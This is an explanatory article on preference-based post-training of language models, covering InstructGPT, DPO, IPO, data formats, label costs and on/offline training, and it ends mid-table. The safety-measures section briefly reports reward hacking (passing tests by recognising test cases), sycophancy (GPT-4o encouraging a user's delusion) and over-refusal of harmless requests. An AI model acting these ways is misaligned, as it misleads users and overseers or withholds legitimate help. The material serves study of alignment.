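# Preference-based post-training of language models: data, stages, online and offline training, and their effects on alignment

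## What is preference-based post-training?

Preference-based post-training turns a language model from a general text predictor into a system that answers people the way they want. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Developers then train the model further on human or automated judgements. These may be demonstrations of good answers, pairs of answers with one marked as better, or single answers marked good or bad. Developers can also supply only prompts, in which case the model writes answers and something else scores them. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though people often use that name for all of these methods.

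### Why a pretrained model needs more training

A pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation. A model with some training on questions and answers replies that the capital is Paris.

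Lambert also compares how two models completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

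The gap matters for safety as well as convenience. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The web contains falsehoods and abuse, so a base model that produces them may be doing the task it was trained for well.

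It is less clear how much post-training adds to the abilities a base model already has. Lambert has described post-training as elicitation, which means drawing out those existing abilities, but he now thinks this description fits light training better than the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

### Policies, log-probabilities and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the word "policy" for a rule that picks an action in a given situation. With a language model, the situation is the prompt, *x*, and the action is the answer, *y*. The policy, π, is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it might give. It builds an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, because logarithms turn a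 long product of small numbers into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

The answer "Paris." to the question about France has two tokens, the word and the full stop. If the policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and then gives the full stop 0.8 (invented numbers), the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a natural log-probability of about −0.92. Training the model towards this answer means raising its log-probability towards zero.

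Most methods also keep a reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from just before the current stage of training. If the reference model gives the same answer a probability of 0.1, or a log-probability of −2.30, then the policy's log-probability is higher by 1.39, which means the policy has become four times as likely to write "Paris." The average of this difference over answers that the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although the difference for a single answer can be negative.

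A KL penalty subtracts this difference, multiplied by a constant β, from whatever reward *r* the answer earned:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

With β at 0.1, the answer "Paris." loses about 0.14 points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase the reward. The penalty is largest where the policy often writes something that the reference model would almost never write. Developers use this penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and a policy trained to maximize it without limit can drift into badly written text that still scores well.

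### The InstructGPT pipeline

Researchers first used human preferences to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and later to train models that summarised text. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same approach to the broad mix of requests that customers sent to the company's models. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and called the result InstructGPT. Their three-stage pipeline became the standard description of RLHF.

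Contractors first wrote answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers token by token. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces a model that answers questions instead of continuing their text.

The team next took several answers to the same prompt from its models and asked contractors to rank them. It used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises the number for the preferred answer relative to the other. The next stage generates more answers than the contractors could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

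The final stage trained the SFT model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and used no new answers or rankings from the contractors. The model wrote an answer to each prompt, and its reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the original SFT model. PPO then updated the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

The team can repeat the last two stages, with people ranking answers from the newest policy and the team training a new reward model on those rankings. In practice, most of the comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from models already trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned mostly from the answers of an earlier model than the one it later scored.

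Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" in general. They put helpfulness first while collecting training data, even where it conflicted with avoiding harm, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward that PPO maximised therefore differed somewhat from the standard the team used to judge the finished model.

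The pipeline is now mostly historical. Lambert describes later recipes that add reinforcement learning against a verifier (a program or rule that checks an answer), or that train several specialist models and combine their skills in one model.

### Three separate choices

The type of data, the order of the stages and the time at which answers are generated can each change while the other two stay the same. InstructGPT was trained first on demonstrations that contractors had written in advance, and last by reinforcement learning on answers that the policy generated during training. Nothing inherent to either method requires imitation to be early and offline or reinforcement learning to be late and online. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation. It sorts methods by where the answers come from, and treats the form of the feedback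 and the combination of stages as further questions.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model in its loss function (the quantity that training reduces). Developers usually run it offline, on pairs they collected beforehand. But as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the loss does not depend on how the pairs were produced.

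They ran the same DPO loss in several regimes by changing one setting, *s*, the number of training updates before the copy of the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. Training is offline when *s* is infinite, because the copy never changes, and fully online when *s* is 1, because the copy changes after every update. They also tried values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. To get fresh pairs without asking people, they had a reward model score several answers and kept the best and the worst. For mathematics problems, they paired an answer that a verifier accepted with one that it rejected. A method described as needing no reward model may therefore still use one to label its data.

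Reinforcement learning can also use stale answers, meaning answers written by an earlier version of the model. Long answers take time to generate, and hardware sits idle while waiting for them, so many developers generate answers and train the model at the same time. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, describes the simplest arrangement. While the trainer uses the first batch of answers to produce version 1 of the model, version 0 writes the second batch, which is one version out of date when the trainer reaches it.

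*DORA* (2026), a system of this kind, sets a cap *K* on the gap between the model version being trained and the version that generated an answer. The asynchronous experiments in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) keep answers up to ten versions old. As *COPC* (2026) describes, the update accounts for the mismatch by comparing each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the stale one.

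Supervised fine-tuning is just as flexible in where its data comes from and when it happens. In rejection sampling, the current model writes many answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune the model on those. The loss is the same as for other demonstrations, but the model wrote these itself. Lambert notes that developers use rejection sampling after instruction tuning or after reinforcement learning. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ran a large round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on a filtered dataset that included answers from the resulting model, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

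### Online and on-policy

Training is online if the policy generates answers as training proceeds, and offline if all the answers existed before training began. Writers often use "on-policy" as a synonym for "online", but it refers to the source of the data rather than the timing. Data are on-policy if the model being trained, or a very recent copy of it, generated them.

| Training run | When the answers are written | Who writes them | Online? | On-policy? |
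|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on contractors' demonstrations | Before training | People | No | No |
| DPO on answers from the starting model | Before training | The policy's starting copy | No | At the outset, then less and less |
| DPO with new weights after every update | During training | The current policy | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on answers up to ten versions old | During training | Older copies of the policy | Yes | Not strictly |

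Strictly on-policy data are rarer than the literature suggests. PPO commonly makes several updates on one batch of answers, so after the first update the batch comes from a slightly older version of the model. The method in *Soft Policy Optimization: Online Off-Policy RL for Sequence Models* (2025) goes further and can mix new answers with others loaded from disk.

Authors also use the term "on-policy" differently. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers reserve it for data from the exact current model, while people who work on preference tuning also apply it to answers from the checkpoint at which tuning began. Under the looser usage, the second row of the table counts as on-policy throughout. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the on-policy/off-policy split only within online methods. A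 claim that "on-policy data help" can therefore refer to quite different experiments.

Who wrote the training answers may matter because each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it. When a model trains on someone else's answer, it learns to continue from that writer's tokens, but in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. Zhao and colleagues argue that answers from another source may therefore never include the partial responses from which this particular model goes wrong.

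A weakness of on-policy data is that they seldom contain behaviour the model does not already produce. If a model never declines dangerous requests, the scorer has no refusal to reward, but a demonstration can supply one.

### Measures of safety

Researchers test a model's resistance to misuse by sending it harmful requests, often disguised, for example as fiction or role-play. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model answers. A lower rate is better, but rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on which attacks the testers try and what they count as an answer.

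A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert gives the example of a user who asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. An early chat model replied that it could not help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". He warns against blaming the training method alone for such replies, because the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to a deployed model also shape them.

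Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea. The user had not made an ordinary harmful request, so neither attack success rate nor over-refusal would capture this failure.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the feedback instead of doing what the developers intended. For example, a model may write a program that passes its unit tests by recognising the test cases, without solving the problem. Sycophancy can also be reward hacking. If the people who compare answers tend to favour the one that agrees with the user, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement highly, and the policy can raise its reward by flattering users.

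## What data does each method need?

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse the request "Write a text message that seems to come from my bank, so that people will send me their PIN." The developer can put this request into the training data in four ways:

| Record | What it contains | What someone had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The request and a good answer: "I can't help trick people into sharing their PINs, but I can explain how to spot such messages." | A full answer |
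| Pair | The request, that refusal marked as preferred, and a convincing fake bank message marked as rejected | Two answers and a choice between them |
| Binary label | The request, the fake bank message and the label "bad" | One answer and a verdict |
| Bare prompt | The request alone | Nothing more |

The demonstration gives the model an answer to imitate but none to avoid. The preference pair adds an answer to avoid, but it only ranks the two, so the preferred one may still be poor. The binary label marks one answer as unacceptable but doesn't include a better one. The bare prompt doesn't mark the request as harmful, so that information has to come from whatever scores the model's answers.

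### The record each method takes

TRL is an open-source post-training library from the company Hugging Face. Its documentation page *Dataset formats and types* lists the record that each training program accepts, and the second column below follows that list. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is an online method that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Record | Scorer needed during training? | Does the model write answers during training? |
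|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations, or plain text | No | No |
| DPO | Pairs | No | No |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | No |
| KTO | Binary labels or pairs | No | No |
| Reward-model training | Pairs | No; a scorer is the result | No |
| GRPO | Bare prompts | Yes: a reward model or verifier | Yes |
| RLOO | Bare prompts | Yes: a reward model or verifier | Yes |
| Online DPO | Bare prompts | Yes: a reward model or another judge | Yes |

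DPO reads its preference pairs from a file, while online DPO generates them during training, so the two methods need different data records. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* uses the policy from before DPO training as the reference model unless the developer supplies another.

The table leaves out PPO because Hugging Face lists its experimental PPO trainer under a file format (tokenized text). In InstructGPT, PPO used prompts without responses, as GRPO does. Hugging Face's library also accepts labels on each step of a solution, which developers use to train reward models that judge reasoning.

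### Converting one record into another

A developer can often convert one kind of record into another, but only by discarding information. Deleting the answers from any record leaves a bare prompt and removes every human judgement. A pair becomes a demonstration if the developer keeps only the preferred answer. For the bank request, that means keeping the refusal and losing the fake message that showed what to avoid.

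The developer turns binary labels into demonstrations in the same way, by keeping the answers marked good and dropping the rest. The bank record in the table above would be dropped, since its only answer is labeled "bad".

Developers can also split a preference pair into two labelled answers, one good and one bad. This works for the bank pair, where the refusal is good and the fake message is bad. But Hugging Face warns that both answers in a pair can be good, or both bad. If an annotator compared two refusals and preferred the more polite one, splitting the pair labels the curt refusal as bad, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it. If both answers were fake bank messages, the better-written one is labelled good. Hugging Face advises developers to check each answer's absolute rating before splitting, for example with a reward model.

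Labels generally cannot be converted into pairs, and Hugging Face offers no tool for doing so. A pair needs two replies to the same prompt, so a good answer about baking bread and a bad answer to the bank request do not form one. If the data contain a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, a developer can pair them by hand. If both answers are labeled good, the labels do not show which is better.

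Preference pairs often omit information from the original judgments. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers often reduce such rankings to a chosen and a rejected answer and ignore how far apart the two were. A pair of refusals that differ slightly in politeness then counts as much as a pair in which one answer refuses and the other explains a workable fraud.

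The number of pairs can also overstate how much people contributed, because one ranking can produce several pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the shuffled pairs because pairs from the same ranking were so closely related, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

### The data behind a scorer

Training on bare prompts seems to need the least data because the labelling happened earlier, when someone built the scorer. A verifier for mathematics needs a correct answer to each problem, and a verifier for code needs unit tests. People or models must produce and check these answers and tests.

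Verifiers of this kind are little help with the bank request, because no exact match or unit test can establish that a request is fraudulent or that a refusal is tactful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, which is why developers still train reward models on pairs.

To train their own reward models, they gathered 40 million preference pairs, largely from public datasets, and used 26 million of them. The first stage ran for eight rounds and accumulated about 1 million pairs. Human annotators checked some of these, and language models labelled others using the human decisions as examples. After each round, the team selected more pairs like those the latest reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without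 human involvement.

The human annotators could consult search engines and language models when labelling, but they had to make the final judgement themselves. A developer who uses one of these reward models to train a policy on a few thousand bare prompts therefore relies on 26 million pairs that someone else prepared, including any mistakes in them.

A scorer can also be based on written principles. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model for a chat assistant that learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from labels produced by a language model. Other systems in the survey use human-written principles, or use an existing language model to score answers during reinforcement learning. This approach replaces thousands of human verdicts with a short document and a judge model. If the document does not cover a case, such as impersonating a bank,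 the verdict depends on what the judge model learned in its own training.

### Dataset sizes

InstructGPT (2022) needed little data by current standards. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without answers for PPO. The PPO prompts all came from customers, while contractors wrote some of the prompts for the other two stages. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so the 33,000 rankings could yield 200,000 or more comparison pairs.

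The team hired about 40 contractors, and those who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Another careful reader would therefore have chosen differently on many of the pairs in such a dataset.

Demonstration datasets have since grown much larger, mainly because language models now write most of the answers. According to Lambert, the 2023 dataset Alpaca has 52,000 examples and around 10 million tokens, while Tülu 3 has more than a million examples and about 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models, has about 10 billion tokens.

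### What labels cost

Prices for human and AI labels vary widely, partly because researchers have priced different tasks. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) bases its price for human labels on a 2021 estimate of the cost of annotating one example. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price of a human pair from what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. For synthetic pairs, it applies commercial prices to the tokens its models used to write and judge the answers.

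*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives the cost of labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. This task is closer to giving a binary label than to comparing a pair of answers, and a short comment takes much less time to read than two long answers. Lambert's figures are for preference data as of 2026.

| Source | Item | Cost with people | Cost with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
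| Raghavendra and colleagues | One annotated example | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.001–$0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One pair | About $1.30 | $0.010 for helpfulness, $0.019 for summaries |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One label on a comment | $0.083 | About $0.001 |
| Lambert | One preference | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |

In every row, AI labels cost at most one-fiftieth as much as human labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Judging accounted for nearly all of the synthetic cost. For the helpfulness data, writing the conversations cost about $16 and judging the answers cost about $1,053. Judging cost more because the judge model voted 32 times on each pair to reduce noise.

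Labels can also cost far more than training. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on hardware that rented for $1.75 an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example (the paper reports $0.00001, which does not match its own inputs). This comparison applies only to training on existing answers, because generating answers during training costs extra.

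The price per label also understates the cost of human data. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the vendor settle the instructions, which raises the cost of each usable pair.

### Whether cheap labels are good enough

Banerjee and colleagues compared how much human and synthetic data improve performance for the same money. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, using either human or synthetic pairs. They measured how often a language model judge preferred each trained model's answer to a reference answer from the test set. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness, and most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars.

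After that, more synthetic data added little and sometimes made the model worse. More human data kept improving the models, but it became competitive only at a budget of $13,000. At that budget, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not beat it on summarisation for any of them.

The human datasets also produced very different results. Training on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines, gave steadily better results as the budget grew. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Reddit scores partly reflect how funny or visible a comment is, and forum comments differ in style from an assistant's answers.

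Using AI judges for both labelling and evaluation may have favoured the synthetic data, although the team used different models for the two jobs. On a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, the evaluation judge agreed with one human annotator 72% of the time and with another 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. The tests covered only helpfulness and summarisation, so they do not show whether synthetic pairs are good enough to teach refusals.

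Combining human and synthetic pairs has given mixed results. When Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two, the mixture usually did worse than the better source alone. *RLTHF* (2025) reports more success from having an AI label all the pairs and people relabel a small, targeted share. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy at predicting human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a summarisation dataset, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing which pairs people label may therefore matter more than buying human pairs in bulk.

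According to Lambert, synthetic data has largely replaced human-written demonstrations because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale. He finds it less clear whether synthetic data can also replace human preference data. Academic studies report that the two perform comparably, but leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Which half of a pair matters more

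A developer buying preference pairs can pay for better preferred answers or for a clearer contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and found that the quality of the preferred answer matters much more.

Part of their argument is mathematical. Let π_w(y | x) be the probability of answer *y* among the preferred answers to prompt *x*, and π_l(y | x) its probability among the rejected ones. If the preferred and rejected answers come independently from these two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

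π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

An answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. For example, if β is 1, an answer that makes up 30% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones triples in weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel out, and the ideal result is a model that reproduces the preferred answers, so it can be no better than they are.

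The team started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had gone through SFT but not DPO. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, also public. They gave each prompt five answers and used a reward model to sort them into five levels from best to worst. Unless stated otherwise, their results are averages over three training runs. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with a fixed baseline's, with an adjustment for length.

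The starting model won 12.7% of these comparisons. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the preferred answer improved from low to best while the rejected answer was always the worst. When the preferred answer was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of which answer was rejected. The pattern was similar but smaller on Open Assistant 2, where improving the preferred answer raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, and changing the rejected answer moved it between 19.2% and 20.9%.

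Better preferred answers usually widen the gap within a pair too, so the team built further UltraFeedback datasets to separate the two effects:

| Change to the pairs | Gain in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Better preferred answers, similar gap | 7.1 to 8.7 |
| Wider gap, with preferred answers also somewhat better | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Wider gap, with identical preferred answers | 0.8 to 1.4 |

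The last row isolates the effect of contrast, which is small. In one comparison, widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers by 3.2 points on the reward model's scale, without changing the preferred answers, added 0.8 percentage points. Raising the preferred answers' average score in another comparison added 8.7 percentage points, even though the change was smaller, at 2.2 points.

The team also tried DPO with a fixed set of preferred answers and with rejected answers that the current policy generated during training. Their theory predicts that this setup should behave almost like SFT on the preferred answers. If the rejected answers are random samples from the policy, the updates that lower their probabilities largely cancel out on average, because the policy's probabilities add up to one. As predicted, the results were close on UltraFeedback, where this form of DPO won 37.6%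 of comparisons and continued SFT won 35.8%.

One result complicates the conclusion that rejected answers matter little. With high-quality preferred answers, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the team replaced some of the rejected answers with ones from the policy itself, so that these made up 10% of the data. Widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers gave a much smaller gain. With weaker preferred answers, the same replacement added only 1.9 points. Who wrote the rejected answer may matter more than how bad it is, at least when the preferred answer is good.

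These results all come from one starting model and from tests of general ability that included no harmful requests. A rejected answer may matter more when it contains the harm the developer wants to prevent, as the fake bank message does.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO does not directly raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the pairs. Their proof treats each answer separately, whereas in a real network, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. Still, if every pair for the bank request contains two fake messages, DPO mainly teaches the model which kind of fake message to write. A developer who wants the model to refuse needs to include a refusal among the preferred answers.

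## How do models learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, pairs or labels?

Offline training computes a loss for each demonstration, pair or label in a fixed dataset and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The methods differ mainly in their loss functions, which determine what the model can learn from each example and which changes to the model go unpenalized.

### Supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*, the SFT loss is the answer's log-probability with the sign reversed:

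L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

If the policy gives "Paris." a probability of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the loss is 0.92. Raising that probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.22.

This loss includes only the demonstrated answer. Because probabilities add up to one, raising that answer's probability lowers the total probability of the others, but the record doesn't show which of them should become less likely. For the bank request, training on the refusal may lower the probability of the fake message, or of an equally good refusal in different words.

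Demonstrations show a model only good answers, but adding bad ones to the training data does not always help much. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, turned the same 3,500 questions about cause and effect into three datasets: correct, reasoned demonstrations; pairs that matched such answers with flawed ones; and 7,000 labelled answers made by splitting the pairs. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% on a test of causal reasoning after a little SFT. Further SFT on the demonstrations raised this to 70.2%, while KTO on the labelled answers reached 57.4% and DPO on the pairs only 52.4%. These questions have one correct result and a standard way to reach it, which suits imitation, so the ranking of methods may differ for requests with many acceptable answers.

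### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as the last stage of InstructGPT, a high average reward on the policy's own answers minus a KL penalty:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π\*, multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because the goal can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*, where the divergence reaches its minimum of zero.

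Suppose the bank request has only two possible answers, and the reference model refuses with probability 0.2 and writes the fake message with probability 0.8. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for writing the message, the best policy refuses 40% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1.

With real text, nobody can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

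r(x, y) = β [log π\*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

An answer's reward is therefore β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the best policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Annotators supply choices rather than rewards, so the derivation also needs a rule that connects the two. Rafailov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

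P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *y_w* is the preferred answer (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one (the loser). If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The model scores answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent people's choices when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

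Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so β log Z(x), the term that nobody could compute, cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Losing this term is harmless because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training. If ρ(y) stands for an answer's log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the DPO loss for one pair is

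L_DPO = −log σ(β [ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)])

The quantity βρ(y) serves as the reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The margin, which is the quantity inside σ, measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Each update raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The update is scaled by a weight, σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong and 0 for pairs it ranks clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

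### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely

Before training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training changes the preferred answer's log-ratio to −1 and the rejected answer's to −6. The margin is then 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. Other changes give exactly the same loss:

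| Preferred answer's log-ratio | Rejected answer's log-ratio | Change in preferred answer's probability | Change in rejected answer's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None | 0.693 |
| +5 | 0 | 148 times higher | None | 0.474 |
| +2 | −3 | 7.4 times higher | 20 times lower | 0.474 |
| −1 | −6 | 2.7 times lower | 403 times lower | 0.474 |

In the last row, the policy has become less likely to give the preferred answer, yet the loss has improved as much as in the second row because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens this gap by making the rejected answer less likely, not by making the preferred one more likely.

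The preferred answer's probability falls in the last row even though every update includes a push that raises it. The same weights produce both answers, and the two often share words, so pushing down the rejected answer can lower the preferred one too. This also happens with real refusals. The probability taken from both answers goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss function has no term for those.

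### What the data must cover

The derivation starts from an average over answers sampled from the policy, but DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset. Both objectives lead to the same policy if the pairs cover the answers the policy might give, so that the comparisons determine each answer's reward relative to the others. For this reason, the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples both answers from the reference model before people compare them. When the answers came from a different model that was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the data.

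Real datasets cover only a tiny part of the possible answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO constrains the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not either probability alone. With too few comparisons, which is nearly always the case, many different policies reach the same loss. An invented example with three possible answers to the bank request shows how different they can be:

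| Answer | Role in the pairs | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Preferred | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Fake text message | Rejected | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Script for a fake phone call | Absent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss because each makes the refusal four times as likely as the fake message. Policy A refuses more than half the time, while Policy B nearly always writes the phone script. Policy A's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.40 and Policy B's is 0.99. An explicit KL penalty would therefore favour Policy A, but DPO never computes that divergence. A jump to Policy B is unlikely in practice because training starts from the reference model and takes small steps, but the loss itself doesn't prevent it.

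DPO can work very well when the data match the assumptions behind its derivation. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. They generated the pairs with models and labelled them with a sentiment classifier, which also served as the true reward in the final test. Across 22 training runs with DPO and other methods, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. But sentiment in short reviews is a narrow task with a known reward, so this result is only weak evidence of how DPO would handle rare and dangerous requests.

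### IPO puts a limit on the gap

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces comparisons between answers with a score for each answer. The second assumes that a reward model can accurately score answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model, but it keeps the first by using the Bradley–Terry model.

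If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DPO's margin then grows without limit and the KL penalty becomes ineffective. A larger β does not fix this, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows at any β.

Ordinary RLHF has some protection against this problem. Its separate reward model usually gives finite scores even to a pair on which everyone agrees, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO loses this protection when it removes the reward model.

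Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the reward with a win rate. The policy maximises the probability that its answer beats an answer from some fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference gives the policy only a limited incentive to move. The resulting loss for one pair is

L_IPO = [ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l) − 1/(2β)]²

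The target of 1/(2β) follows from the limit on win rates. Suppose there are only two answers, the fixed policy gives each half the time, and the first always beats the second. Counting a tie as half a win, the first answer wins 75% of its comparisons and the second wins 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by β gives 1/(2β).

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The log-ratios in the earlier example, −1 and −6, differ by exactly 5, so the IPO loss is zero. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) explains that the loss rises again if the gap widens further. At a gap of 10, the loss is 25, the same as before training, when the gap was 0.

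The difference from DPO becomes clearer if many people judge the same pair and some of them disagree. The following gaps minimise each loss when β is 0.1:

| Share of people who prefer the first answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
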